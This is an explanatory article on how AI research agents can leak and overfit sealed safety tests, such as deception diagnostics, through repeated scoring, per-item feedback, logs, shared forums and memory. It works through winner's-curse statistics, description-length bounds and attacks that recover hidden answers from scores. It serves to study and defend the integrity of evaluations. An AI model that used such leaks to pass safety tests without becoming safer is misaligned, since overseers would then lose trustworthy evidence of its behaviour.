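# How AI research agents can leak and exploit sealed safety tests

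## What is a sealed safety test, and how can it leak without being seen?

A sealed diagnostic is a safety test that an AI developer keeps out of training and development and uses only to check whether a model is as safe as it seems. It might measure how often the model lies under pressure or works around a restriction. The result is informative only if no person or AI system has shaped the model to suit the test.

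Developers need sealed tests because they cannot directly measure alignment, which is roughly whether an AI system pursues what its developers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and then watch what it does. Researchers instead use proxies such as honesty tests, staged temptations and probes of the model's internals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its Astra model, describes a test in which a second model blocks a command as unsafe and evaluators record whether Astra stops, looks for a safer route or tries to get past the block. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training and did not use it in training. A test can also be only partly sealed. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, which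 try to talk a model out of its refusals, came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data.

### Three uses of a measurement

A lab with a good deception test can use it as a training signal, with an algorithm adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the score. It can use the test as a validation metric by training several candidate models without it, then scoring them and keeping the best. Or it can seal the test and use it only after it has finished training and selecting a model.

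*Validating Against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different to Training Against One* (MacDermott, 2025) uses an example to show how much it matters whether a lab trains against a test or saves it for the end. In the example, one in ten of the lab's training ideas produces an aligned model, and the lab's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. A small change in the weights is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass. If the lab trains against the test, MacDermott expects training to make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%. If the lab instead runs the test only at the end of training, discards any model that fails and tries another idea at random, a pass means a 50% chance of alignment, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 would pass.

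It matters here that the draws are random, because the lab then learns nothing from a failure except that it must draw again. MacDermott concedes that real developers do use earlier scores to pick the next idea, push the score as high as it will go, and can overfit, meaning that they end up with a model suited to the particular test. But MacDermott thinks this is far less of a problem in practice than training on the test directly.

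Suppose the lab moderately overfits to the test by learning from past scores, which raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 50%, while aligned models still pass 90% of the time. Out of every 100 models, 9 aligned and 45 misaligned ones now pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 17% chance of being aligned, down from 50%, even though the test items haven't changed.

Statisticians describe the same loss in terms of independence. The usual guarantee that a model's score on a sample is close to its true performance assumes that nobody used the sample to choose the model. Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this assumption fails once the choice of model depends on feedback from the test set, even if the test set stays hidden and the training data stay clean.

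Training on a test can still be worthwhile, even if it uses up the test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, accepts that training on a proxy usually makes it a worse measure, but argues that this may be outweighed by an increase in the share of aligned models. With MacDermott's figures, a method that raised that share from 10% to 60% would do better than leaving the test untouched, even if every model then passed it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) argues that developers should decide which proxies to train on and which to hold back, because proxies are much more useful for evaluation if developers have not trained on them. This only works if developers can tell which tests they have already used up.

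A hidden test can become a validation set if researchers use it to make even one choice. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in which AI agents tried to fix faults such as deception in small models. The agents worked to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks for each fault, while the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from them. The researchers then compared the leading methods on the hidden benchmark and chose the highest scorer for further study. They say this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations, became the final test because they had not used its results to select anything.

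### Contamination and leakage

The familiar way to spoil a test is contamination, in which test questions or answers enter the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. A crawler picks up the benchmark's files or a blog post that works through the problems. A team fine-tunes on exercises that happen to resemble the test questions, or someone deliberately adds test questions to the training data to climb a leaderboard. Paraphrases and translations also count, since they preserve the structure of the problem.

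Leakage is any flow of information from a sealed diagnostic into the choices that shape the model it is meant to check, and contamination is one special case. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) also treats contamination as a kind of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reserves "benchleaking" for test examples that enter training, and uses "benchmaxxing" for a developer who writes similar examples, tunes to the answer format or guesses what the grader rewards, without training on the test examples themselves. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) distinguishes contamination, which happens offline when somebody assembles the training corpus, from its online counterpart, which happens during the search for a better system, through the information available to the searching model.

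Contamination is easier to detect than a leak through results. Investigators can search the training data for the text of the test. A benchmark's makers can plant a unique string of characters in their files and look for it later. Researchers can also show a model a few test items and see whether it writes out others. Rewording the test items defeats the simplest of these checks, but there is still text to look for. A leak through results doesn't copy any of the test's text, so all three checks can come back clean. The only evidence is in the project's history of which choices people or agents made after seeing which results.

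### What a research agent does

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Such agents now run safety training experiments. Bowkis and colleagues list optimising against alignment metrics as one of the tasks in an early stage of automation.

In the set-up that Chen and colleagues built, five agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, work side by side on one fault. Each agent reads a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of methods tried so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its favourite. After its code is checked, the agent trains a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and hands the trained weights to a separate evaluator. The evaluator returns an overall score, a result for each benchmark the agents are optimising, and a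 pass-or-fail verdict on whether the model has kept its general abilities. The agent never sees a test item. It posts the result and a copy of the code to a forum it shares with the other four, then starts again in a fresh session with a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. The loop runs for up to 48 hours.

### One hidden test, several rounds

As a hypothetical example, a lab has a deception test of 200 items. Each item puts a model in a situation where a lie would be convenient, and a grader marks the reply honest or deceptive. The score is the number of honest replies. The lab wants to keep the test as a sealed diagnostic, so it stores the items on a machine that its research agent cannot access. But it lets the agent submit a model and get back a score, and each such request is called a query.

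The untrained model scores 120. The agent trains it on examples of people admitting mistakes, and the score rises to 128, so the agent keeps the recipe. It doubles the number of those examples, and the score falls to 127. It undoes that change and adds conversations in which an employer asks for help with a cover-up. The score rises to 141.

By this point the agent has some reason to think that many of the hidden items involve pressure from a person in authority, and that few involve admitting mistakes. It writes more cover-up conversations for the next round. This is adaptive reuse, in which the agent queries the same test repeatedly and uses earlier results to choose each new candidate. The lab hasn't shown the agent any of the hidden items, and the training data contain none.

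The 13-point difference between the first recipe and the third may have three sources. Some of it may be honesty that carries over to any setting, because a model that has practised refusing cover-ups may well lie less in general. Some may be fit to this test's idea of deception. If only a handful of the 200 items concern flattering a customer, for example, the agent has little reason to work on flattery. And some may be luck, since a second training run of the same recipe could land a few items higher or lower, and an agent that keeps whatever scored best tends to keep its lucky runs. We can't tell from the score alone how much each source contributed, but the share due to luck grows with the number of queries, at a rate that statisticians can bound. A fresh set of 200 items from the same authors would expose the luck but probably not the neglect of flattery, because the new set would neglect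 it too. Even a perfectly sealed test is limited by its authors' idea of deception. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the agent study, calls its evaluations only proxies for misalignment in deployment.

Scores are the most obvious way for information to leak out of a sealed test, and they can reveal much more than a single total. Allouah and Duchi observe that benchmarks commonly release results task by task. If the evaluator had split the 200 items into five groups of forty and reported a score for each, the agent could have seen after one query which kind of lie gave the model the most trouble, instead of inferring it from three rounds of trial and error.

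Supporting material can also leak a sealed test, and it is harder to police because so much of it looks like housekeeping. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Information can also leak from the test back to the research agent. An error log that mentions a folder called "insider_trading", or a one-line summary noting that the model tends to hide losses from clients, would be enough to steer the next recipe, even though neither contains a test item or a score. Persistent memory, meaning the notes, logs or shared forums that pass results from one agent session to the next, makes this worse because a new session begins with everything that earlier ones worked out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the related point that a system can adapt to an evaluator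 without any change to a model's weights if a revised prompt or a shared memory preserves what it has learned.

The third carrier is decisions made by people who know the results. Suppose the lab cuts the agent off from both scores and logs, but a manager reads the three results in private and tells the agent to carry on from the third recipe. The agent now knows that the third recipe beat the other two, which is most of what it had used the scores to learn. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) criticises existing safeguards for restricting feedback without accounting for what the decision to promote a candidate reveals. The same fact can leak without an instruction, for example if a colleague who has seen the results remarks over lunch that cover-ups look promising.

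The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a version of this worry about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a model family from 2025. According to the card, staff ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide the work. Nostalgebraist argued that a model that survives this process is guaranteed to pass the tests, and might just be the first "lucky roll" to do so. People who had co-written the card replied that this misdescribed the release in several ways. One of them said the team considered how much a given evaluation had already informed training and shifted its attention to others accordingly, but granted that the separation was not completely strict, since the team had not deliberately ignored any evaluation until the end.

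Waiting until the end would have helped, though perhaps less than it seems. As nostalgebraist notes, a developer whose model fails the last test will presumably try to fix the model, so the test still ends up guiding development. If the lab saves its 200 items for the final week, sees a poor score, orders repairs and runs the test again, it is using the items as a validation metric the second time. As a partial remedy, nostalgebraist proposes that certain tests give feedback much less often than the rest, ideally only once, when there is no work left for the result to influence.

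## How much can be learned from scores alone?

A score can mislead a lab even if nobody learns anything from it. Suppose a lab tries 150 methods for making a model more honest. None of them works, and every resulting model is honest in exactly half of the situations that the lab's 200-item deception test samples from. Each model should give about 100 honest replies, but some will give more on these particular items and some fewer. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the 150 scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 2.65 standard errors above the true rate. That model will score around 59%, about 9 points above its true rate, by luck alone.

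Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of methods. The best of 10 would look about 5 points too good, and the best of 1,000 about 11. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so on a 10,000-item test the best of 150 would look only 1.3 points too good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that the effect persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise.

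Real methods differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the expected inflation of the best of K methods:

inflation = (1 − r) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the methods' measured scores, r is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, about 2.65 for 150). When all methods are equally good, r is zero and the formula gives the 9 points above. If the methods' true rates also had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, r would be one half. The best scorer would then score about 13 points above the average method and lose about half of that lead on fresh items.

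### Why related methods gain less from luck

When a research agent tries 150 methods, they are usually related. It doubles the number of training examples, or swaps one kind of conversation for another, and the resulting models succeed and fail on mostly the same items. If the lab happened to draw an easy set of items, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any variant beat the others. Only luck specific to one variant can do that. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) observes that, in the extreme case, identical tries cannot inflate the maximum score at all.

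The standard way to model this is to multiply the inflation by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two variants' scores over repeated draws of the items. If ρ is 0.75, the 9 points fall to a little under 5. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated variants need the same statistical allowance as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They chose 27 because Meta had privately tested that many variants of its Llama 4 model before one release.

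Models get the same questions right and wrong more often than their accuracy alone would suggest. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a long-used image recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By a standard calculation, about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account roughly quadrupled that number.

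But ρ is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen examined variants of one small model on two benchmarks, a knowledge test with 14,042 items and a maths test with 1,319. Across all the items together, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, so most of the noise in the average comes from the small maths test, where the variants disagreed more. The correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. For our 150 methods, a correlation of 0.90 would mean about 3 points of inflation, and 0.46 about 7. The lower figure also depends on what we treat as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the knowledge test instead of single questions.

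On a large public leaderboard, the inflation can be fairly small. Xu and colleagues studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, when it listed 173 models and the leaders scored 79.2%. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500. From this they estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high. The inflation would have been nearly 5 points if the 173 models had been equally good and independent, but most of them are well behind the leaders. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Even 0.9 points matters when the top scores are close, and 7 of the 13 increases in SWE-bench Verified's top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

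Reusing a small test inflates scores much more. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many generations, keeping a rewrite whenever it beat the current version on the same small test. They also scored the final version on 600 items that the loop never used. With 16 items in the reused test, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that test than on the unused items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In some runs that started from an already competent instruction, scores on the 16-item test rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused items fell by 2.2 points on one task and stayed flat on the other. Most rewrites after the first did harm, which makes the problem worse because a harmful rewrite can beat the current version only by luck.

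### When earlier scores shape the next candidate

A statistician testing 150 methods fixed in advance can correct for luck by allowing for 150 chances of a fluke. Nobody could have listed the candidates in Hu and Tang's loops beforehand, because each rewrite started from whichever version had won so far. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the usual corrections don't apply when earlier results on the same data determine what to test next.

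The agent described earlier doubled the examples of people admitting mistakes, saw its score slip from 128 to 127, and then turned to cover-ups. If the lab had drawn a different 200 items, the second score might have been 133, and the agent might have doubled the examples again. The cover-up model therefore exists partly because of which items the lab drew, which makes it, in mathematical terms, a function of the test. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) traces the failure of classical confidence bounds to this dependence.

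Correcting for the number of tests that the agent ran doesn't solve the problem. A 200-item test has 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200. The agent's first submission is fixed, but its second could be any of 201 models, depending on the first score, and its third could be any of 40,401 (201 × 201). *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) draws these possibilities as a tree that branches at every score. The agent submits only three models, so a correction for three tests allows for three chances of a fluke. But which three it submits, out of the 40,603 in the tree, depends partly on the test items themselves. Many branches would lead to much the same model, which is one reason the real damage may be smaller than the count suggests.

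Scientists know this problem from ordinary statistics. Dwork and colleagues recount a simulation by the statistician David Freedman in which the outcome was unrelated to any of the explanatory variables. Freedman kept the variables that looked significant and ran a regression on the same data, which still found significant relationships. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) concludes that standard significance levels don't account for the many analyses a researcher could have chosen to run. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after a round of use.

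### A bound from counting possible messages

We can still get a guarantee if we count every message that the agent might have received, instead of the tests it ran. Let M be the number of different sequences of answers that the test could possibly send to the agent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

The error is the gap between the final model's score on the test and its true rate over the population of situations from which the items were drawn. Here n is the number of items, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ (delta) is the risk we accept that the bound fails, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. The bound assumes that the items were drawn independently, that each contributes between 0 and 1 to the average, and that the agent learns about them only through the answers. It is called a description-length bound because log₂ M is the number of bits needed to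 describe what the agent received. Dwork and colleagues introduced the argument for use in adaptive analysis, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies it to AI research agents.

The proof starts with a single model that the agent chose before the lab drew any items. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of independent, bounded quantities is to stray far from its expected value. Here it gives a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²) that the model's score is wrong by more than ε.

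In principle, we could list every possible sequence of answers, with the model the agent would end up with after each, before the lab draws the items. This is possible because the agent's choices depend on the items only through the answers, and we can fix any random seeds beforehand. The list contains M models. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that at least one model on the list has a score wrong by more than ε is at most 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The guarantee covers the agent's final model because that model is on the list whatever answers the agent receives.

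Suppose the lab gives the agent 200 one-bit answers, such as whether each new model beat the best so far. There are 2^200 possible sequences of answers, and with δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 200 × ln 2 + ln 40, or about 142.3. The bound is √(142.3 / 400), or about 60 points, on a 200-item test, and √(142.3 / 20,000), or about 8 points, on a 10,000-item test. The table compares this with other ways of using the same tests.

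| What the lab does with the test | M | Bound with 200 items | Bound with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one model, fixed in advance | 1 | 10 points | 1.4 points |
| Picks the best of 200 models, all fixed in advance | 200 | 15 points | 2.1 points |
| Gives the agent 200 one-bit answers | 2^200 | 60 points | 8 points |
| Gives the agent 200 exact scores | (n + 1)^200 | over 100 points | 30 points |

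These figures are ceilings, and a real agent may stay far below them. But a ceiling of 60 points is useless as a guarantee, because if a model is honest half the time, its score can't be off by more than 50 points anyway. The lab would need about 28,000 items to lower the ceiling for 200 one-bit answers to 5 points.

The same arithmetic applies to leaks that don't look like scores. If the agent had fixed its three recipes without seeing any results, the manager's instruction about which one to continue with is one of three possible messages, and it raises the ceiling on a 200-item test only from 9.6 to 10.9 points. Free text could raise it much more. A log entry of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10^160 forms. That puts the ceiling at 14 points even with 10,000 items, higher than for all 200 one-bit answers. Bertran and colleagues warn that this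 count is loose, because it gives every string of tokens equal weight although real notes would come from a much smaller set. But fewer possible messages always mean a tighter bound, and some proposed feedback rules rely on this.

### What a determined analyst can do

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that comes close to the ceiling when the test returns exact scores. For example, an analyst who doesn't know the answers to 200 yes/no questions submits 150 sets of random answers and looks at the scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) uses a variant in which the analyst keeps any set that scores above half and reverses every answer in the others. Each set now agrees with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, by about 3 percentage points on average. The analyst then submits the majority answer to each question across the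 150 sets.

The small advantages add up across the sets, while the errors tend to cancel. The vote should score about 75% on the test, although it is still guessing on any new question. The luckiest of the 150 random sets would have reached only about 59%. The example also shows why correcting for the number of tests isn't enough. For 151 submissions fixed in advance, the formula limits the error in a score to 15 points, but the last submission's score is off by 25.

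Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that used 4,000 labels and held back another 8,000. The final submission's score rose on the 4,000 labels but stayed near chance on the 8,000 held back. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 items, the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

In general, this kind of attack inflates a score by an amount of order √(k/n), where k is the number of queries and n the number of items. Quadrupling the queries doubles the inflation, and to keep it constant, the test has to grow as fast as the number of queries. If the candidates are fixed in advance, the error grows only as √(ln k / n), where k is the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 then raises the error by about 40%, whereas the same increase in adaptive queries can multiply the inflation by ten, unless the score reaches its maximum first. Feldman, Frostig and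 Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call this difference "an exponential loss in k".

Altering the scores before returning them, for example by adding noise, can help prevent this, but only up to a point. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that, for a test with n items, no computationally efficient way of answering can stay accurate for more than roughly n³ queries if the analyst may choose each query based on earlier answers. If the queries are fixed in advance, plain averages stay accurate even when the number of queries grows exponentially with n. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit from n³ to n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which essentially matches what the best efficient methods can achieve.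 For a 200-item test, n² is 40,000, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem ignores constant factors.

Hardt and Ullman's proof shows how the protection breaks down. Their analyst knows the population but not which items the lab drew from it. It asks questions built from fingerprinting codes, which companies can use to trace pirated copies of a film to the customer who leaked them. If the answers are accurate enough to be useful, the analyst can work out one hidden item from a round of about n² questions. It then leaves that item out and repeats the process until it knows almost the whole sample. It can then easily find a question whose answer on the sample differs from the correct answer for the population. The result relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and on items with many features, which long conversations presumably have.

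An agent trying to make a model honest has no reason to submit random guesses, and studies of ordinary research find much milder effects. Attacks are also harder when each item has many possible answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Feldman and colleagues' best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries. A yes/no test lacks that protection. Hiding the items doesn't stop the attack either, because an attacker who has never seen the questions can submit models that answer them by an arbitrary fixed rule. So a lab that lets an agent query a test without limit is relying on how the agent chooses to search, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the agent will search harmlessly.

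### Better on the test, no safer elsewhere

All of these bounds concern overfitting to the sampled items. They compare a model's score on those items with its rate over the population the items came from, which is whatever the test's designers chose to sample. Hardt and Recht make the same distinction for machine learning in general. In the theory, generalisation means doing well on more data from the same source, and a model that does so may still do badly on data from other sources.

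Suppose that 95% of the situations the test's authors draw from involve pressure from a superior and 5% involve flattering a customer. The starting model is honest 60% of the time in both. The agent trains it on conversations about cover-ups, which raises honesty under pressure to 90% and leaves flattery at 60%. The model is now honest in 88.5% of the situations the authors draw from. It would score about the same on fresh items from them, so the validation gap (the difference between performance on a reused test and on fresh examples of the same kind) would be about zero. But if the temptations to lie in real use are split evenly between the two situations, the model will be honest only 75% of the time. The lab would overestimate its honesty by 13.5 points without any overfitting to the items.

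Restricting the agent's feedback gives much less protection against this. The agent may only need to know which of eight kinds of lie dominates the test to work out where to concentrate, and it can learn that from three bits of feedback. With M = 8, the ceiling on overfitting for a 10,000-item test rises only from 1.4 to 1.7 points, so the lab could keep an excellent guarantee while the agent learned exactly which kind of honesty the test rewards. To detect this, the lab would need another test with a different mix of situations, which the agent had not used to choose its training data.

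## Why might AI agents extract more than a human team?

People overuse tests too, so research agents are a special problem only if they get much more information out of the same test. In the counting argument above, k answers feed into the choice of the final model and each can take v values, which gives v^k possible messages, or k × log₂ v bits. A team can raise the number of bits by making more queries per day or getting more detail in each answer. It can also raise k without extra queries by sharing answers and keeping them for longer, so that more of them inform each choice.

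### Queries per day

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on small models, the evaluator scored roughly 150 methods for each fault in at most 48 hours, so the five agents together made at least 75 queries a day. A single agent can be almost as fast. In *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one agent revised a small model's training data to improve its instruction following, and it got 32 retrained models scored in 11.5 hours. The pace drops with larger models, as the table shows.

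| Study and model size | Agents | Length of run | Models scored | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2–7 billion parameters | 5 | Up to 48 hours | About 150 | At least 75 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32 billion | 12 | 7 days | 340 | 49 |
| Chen and colleagues, 72 billion | 12 | 7 days | 227 | 32 |
| He and colleagues, 1.7 billion | 1 | 11.5 hours | 32 | 67 |

In the seven-day runs, each agent had eight graphics processors to itself but got only three or four models scored per day, compared with about 15 in the small-model runs, most likely because larger models take longer to train and test. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents chose training data and rewards for other models, and running the experiments, including waiting for them, took 57–69% of the time spent on each idea. If a training run takes a week, agents have to wait as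 long as people do, and most of their speed advantage disappears.

These counts can also understate how often a team uses a test. Ding and colleagues' system saved a copy of the model after each pass through the training data, up to 13 times, and scored every copy on the same 30 maths problems to choose which to keep. A run with 15 candidate datasets could therefore use those problems 195 times before it compared any two candidates.

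None of these studies measured how often people would query the same evaluator. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers but only asked them to write down training methods, with up to eight hours per idea. The researchers couldn't revise a method after seeing its score. The comparison below assumes that each member of a five-person team submits one model per working day.

| | Five people | Five agents | Where the figures come from |
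|---|---|---|---|
| Models scored per worker per day | 1 | 15 | Measured for agents, assumed for people |
| Days worked per week | 5 | 7 | Assumed |
| Models scored per week | 25 | 525 | Calculated |
| Labour cost per worker per hour | $150 | $4 | Reported by Chen and colleagues |
| Labour cost per model scored | $1,200 | $6.40 | Calculated, with an eight-hour day for people |
| Colleagues' results each worker can see | Some | All | Set by the researchers for agents, assumed for people |
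| Record left after the project | Memories and partial notes | Every score and a copy of the code, if the lab keeps the files | Assumed for people; follows from the set-up for agents |

The costs leave out graphics processors, which both teams need. The 21-fold difference in weekly queries assumes that each person submits one model a day, and would shrink to sevenfold at three a day. People can also write a script that tries a hundred settings overnight, but they have to fix those settings in advance. That inflates scores much less than choosing each experiment after seeing the last result, as an agent can.

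If none of the methods worked and their scores varied independently, the best of 25 would score about 7 points too high on a 200-item test, and the best of 525 about 11 points too high. So luck alone would inflate the best score by only 4 more points. Under the deliberate majority-vote attack, inflation grows with the square root of the number of queries, so 21 times as many queries would multiply it by about 4.6, provided the test is large enough that the score doesn't reach its maximum. Where real agents fall between these cases depends on how much they learn from each answer.

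### Detail in each answer

A total score on a 200-item test can take 201 values, so it carries at most 7.7 bits, while a list of which items the model passed can take 2^200 values and carries up to 200 bits. If an agent uses a single result to choose its next model, the error in that model's score is at most 15 points when the result is a total score and at most 60 points when it is a list.

Adding more items, the usual remedy, doesn't help here because the list grows with the test. With 10,000 items, the ceiling is still 59 points.

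In the yes/no quiz from the previous section, an analyst who saw only total scores needed 150 random submissions to reach about 75%. If the analyst could see which answers were right, one submission would reveal every answer, and reversing the wrong ones would give a perfect score.

An agent that trains models can't simply reverse its wrong answers, but it can still use the list. Suppose two recipes both score 128 out of 200. From the totals, the agent might conclude they do the same thing. If the list shows that each recipe passes 20 items that the other fails, the agent has good reason to combine them, and the combination could score as high as 148. If the list also includes the text of the failed conversations, the agent can see what kind of pressure made the model lie.

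Evaluators often return more than a total but less than a full list of results. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the agents got a separate result for each of three to five benchmarks, averaging about 200 items each. If we treat each result as a count of passes, that comes to between 23 and 38 bits per query. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so the separate results also identified the lagging benchmark that the agents had to work on.

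He and colleagues gave their system more detailed feedback as it worked on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. After each round, the system received scores by category and a record of every failure. Accuracy in one category, which required the model to repeat an instruction word for word, stayed near 40% for eight rounds. In the ninth, an agent wrote training examples for that skill and accuracy rose to 75.6%. The same approach failed in a category about odd and even syllables, where the model scored zero in all three rounds that agents targeted it.

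The researchers checked the new examples for wording that overlapped with the test. This checks for contamination, but it wouldn't have detected leakage, because the agent used the test results only to choose a skill. Using the results this way was legitimate because IFEval was an open target, but the same failure reports from a sealed diagnostic would have revealed what it measured.

More detail is useful only if someone reads it. In another of He and colleagues' experiments, a single agent could already read everything that each round produced. The researchers then added four more agents, which separately studied the training data, the failures, the course of training and the history of earlier rounds, and each proposed one change. After 30 rounds, the larger team's best IFEval score was 67.1%, compared with 60.6% for the single agent. The single agent completed 50 rounds in the time the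 team took for 30, but still reached only 62.35%. The larger team therefore got a higher score from fewer queries, but because the test was reused, some of the gain may be overfitting to IFEval.

Ding and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback more directly. Their agents chose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to train a model. The reused test was the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, and a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct. The best model solved 14 problems when the planning agent saw only scores, and 15 when it could also see the raw records of each experiment. The average over four held-out benchmarks barely changed, from 60.12% to 60.57%.

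The full system, which added agents to analyse the records and a structured memory, did better, solving 17 problems and averaging 65.58% on the held-out benchmarks. This fits He and colleagues' finding that agents need help to use detailed feedback. But each of these figures comes from the best of only three runs, so the advantage could be luck. The full system's other two runs solved 15 and 14 problems and averaged 60.47% and 59.63% on the held-out benchmarks, about the same as the simpler versions.

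Still, agents can do this kind of reading at a scale that people would rarely attempt. For each candidate in the data selection experiments, Ding and colleagues' reviewing model read all 384 training examples and every answer the trained model gave on the reused test (960 answers for the maths competition). Reviewing a run of five candidates cost about $12.55, which would cover five minutes of one person's time at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

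### Sharing results

Sharing results matters because it lets one worker's query influence everyone's next choice. Suppose five agents each receive 30 one-bit answers from a 10,000-item test. If they work separately and the lab keeps the best of their final models, that model depends on one agent's 30 answers and the lab's choice among five, and the ceiling on the error in its score is 3.6 points. If the agents pool their results, the final model can depend on all 150 answers, and the ceiling rises to 7.3 points even though the total number of queries is the same.

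Chen and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the agents closed. With the shared forum, the best of the first 150 methods closed 23.3% of the gap. The best method closed 17.1% without the forum, when the five agents could not see each other's results or the leaderboard.

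The experiment can't show how much of this six-point difference came from information leaking through the forum. The forum carried code as well as scores, so the agents may have gained by building on each other's programs. The researchers also measured headroom on the same benchmarks the agents were trying to score well on, so we can't tell how much of the difference reflects real honesty and how much reflects fitting to the test.

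There may also be no difference at all. Each condition was a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same condition vary by more than the gaps between conditions. In the same set of experiments, agents with a prepared literature review but no internet access closed 29.4%, six points more than agents with internet access. That difference is about as large as the apparent benefit of a shared forum, but internet access is unlikely to harm research that much, so both differences may be noise.

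To find out how much the forum leaks, researchers would need several runs per condition, including a condition in which agents share code but not scores. They would also need to score the winners on a benchmark that no agent had used. If sharing scores raised results on the reused benchmarks but not on the unused one, that would be evidence of harmful leakage.

Ding and colleagues' records show in more detail how one agent's results can shape another's choices. In one run, three planning agents looked for training data that would make a model better at writing code. The second agent found that choosing examples with clear programming tasks worked well. It then replaced some long solutions with medium-length ones, and the score fell. The first agent used both results and guessed that the trouble was repetition, not length. It removed repetitive examples while keeping the lengths the same,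 and the share of problems the model solved on the reused test rose from 44.87% to 48.06%, the highest in the run.

One agent's failed experiment helped another find the winning model. That model also solved 32.2% of a set of later problems that the agents had not used, compared with 25.85% for a model trained on randomly chosen data. So at least part of what the agents learned from each other was useful beyond the reused test. A lab that stops agents from sharing will also lose some of these improvements.

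### Memory

People can remember a surprising test result for years, but they forget most of the detail. An agent's memory depends on its files. In a study by He and colleagues, a single agent kept its whole project in one session, which could hold about 258,000 tokens. Training logs and other output filled the session so often that the system had to compress it into a summary ten times in 11.5 hours. The agent got its best result in round 9, then spent the next 23 rounds making the same kind of change without beating that result. An agent that keeps no proper records can forget faster than a person.

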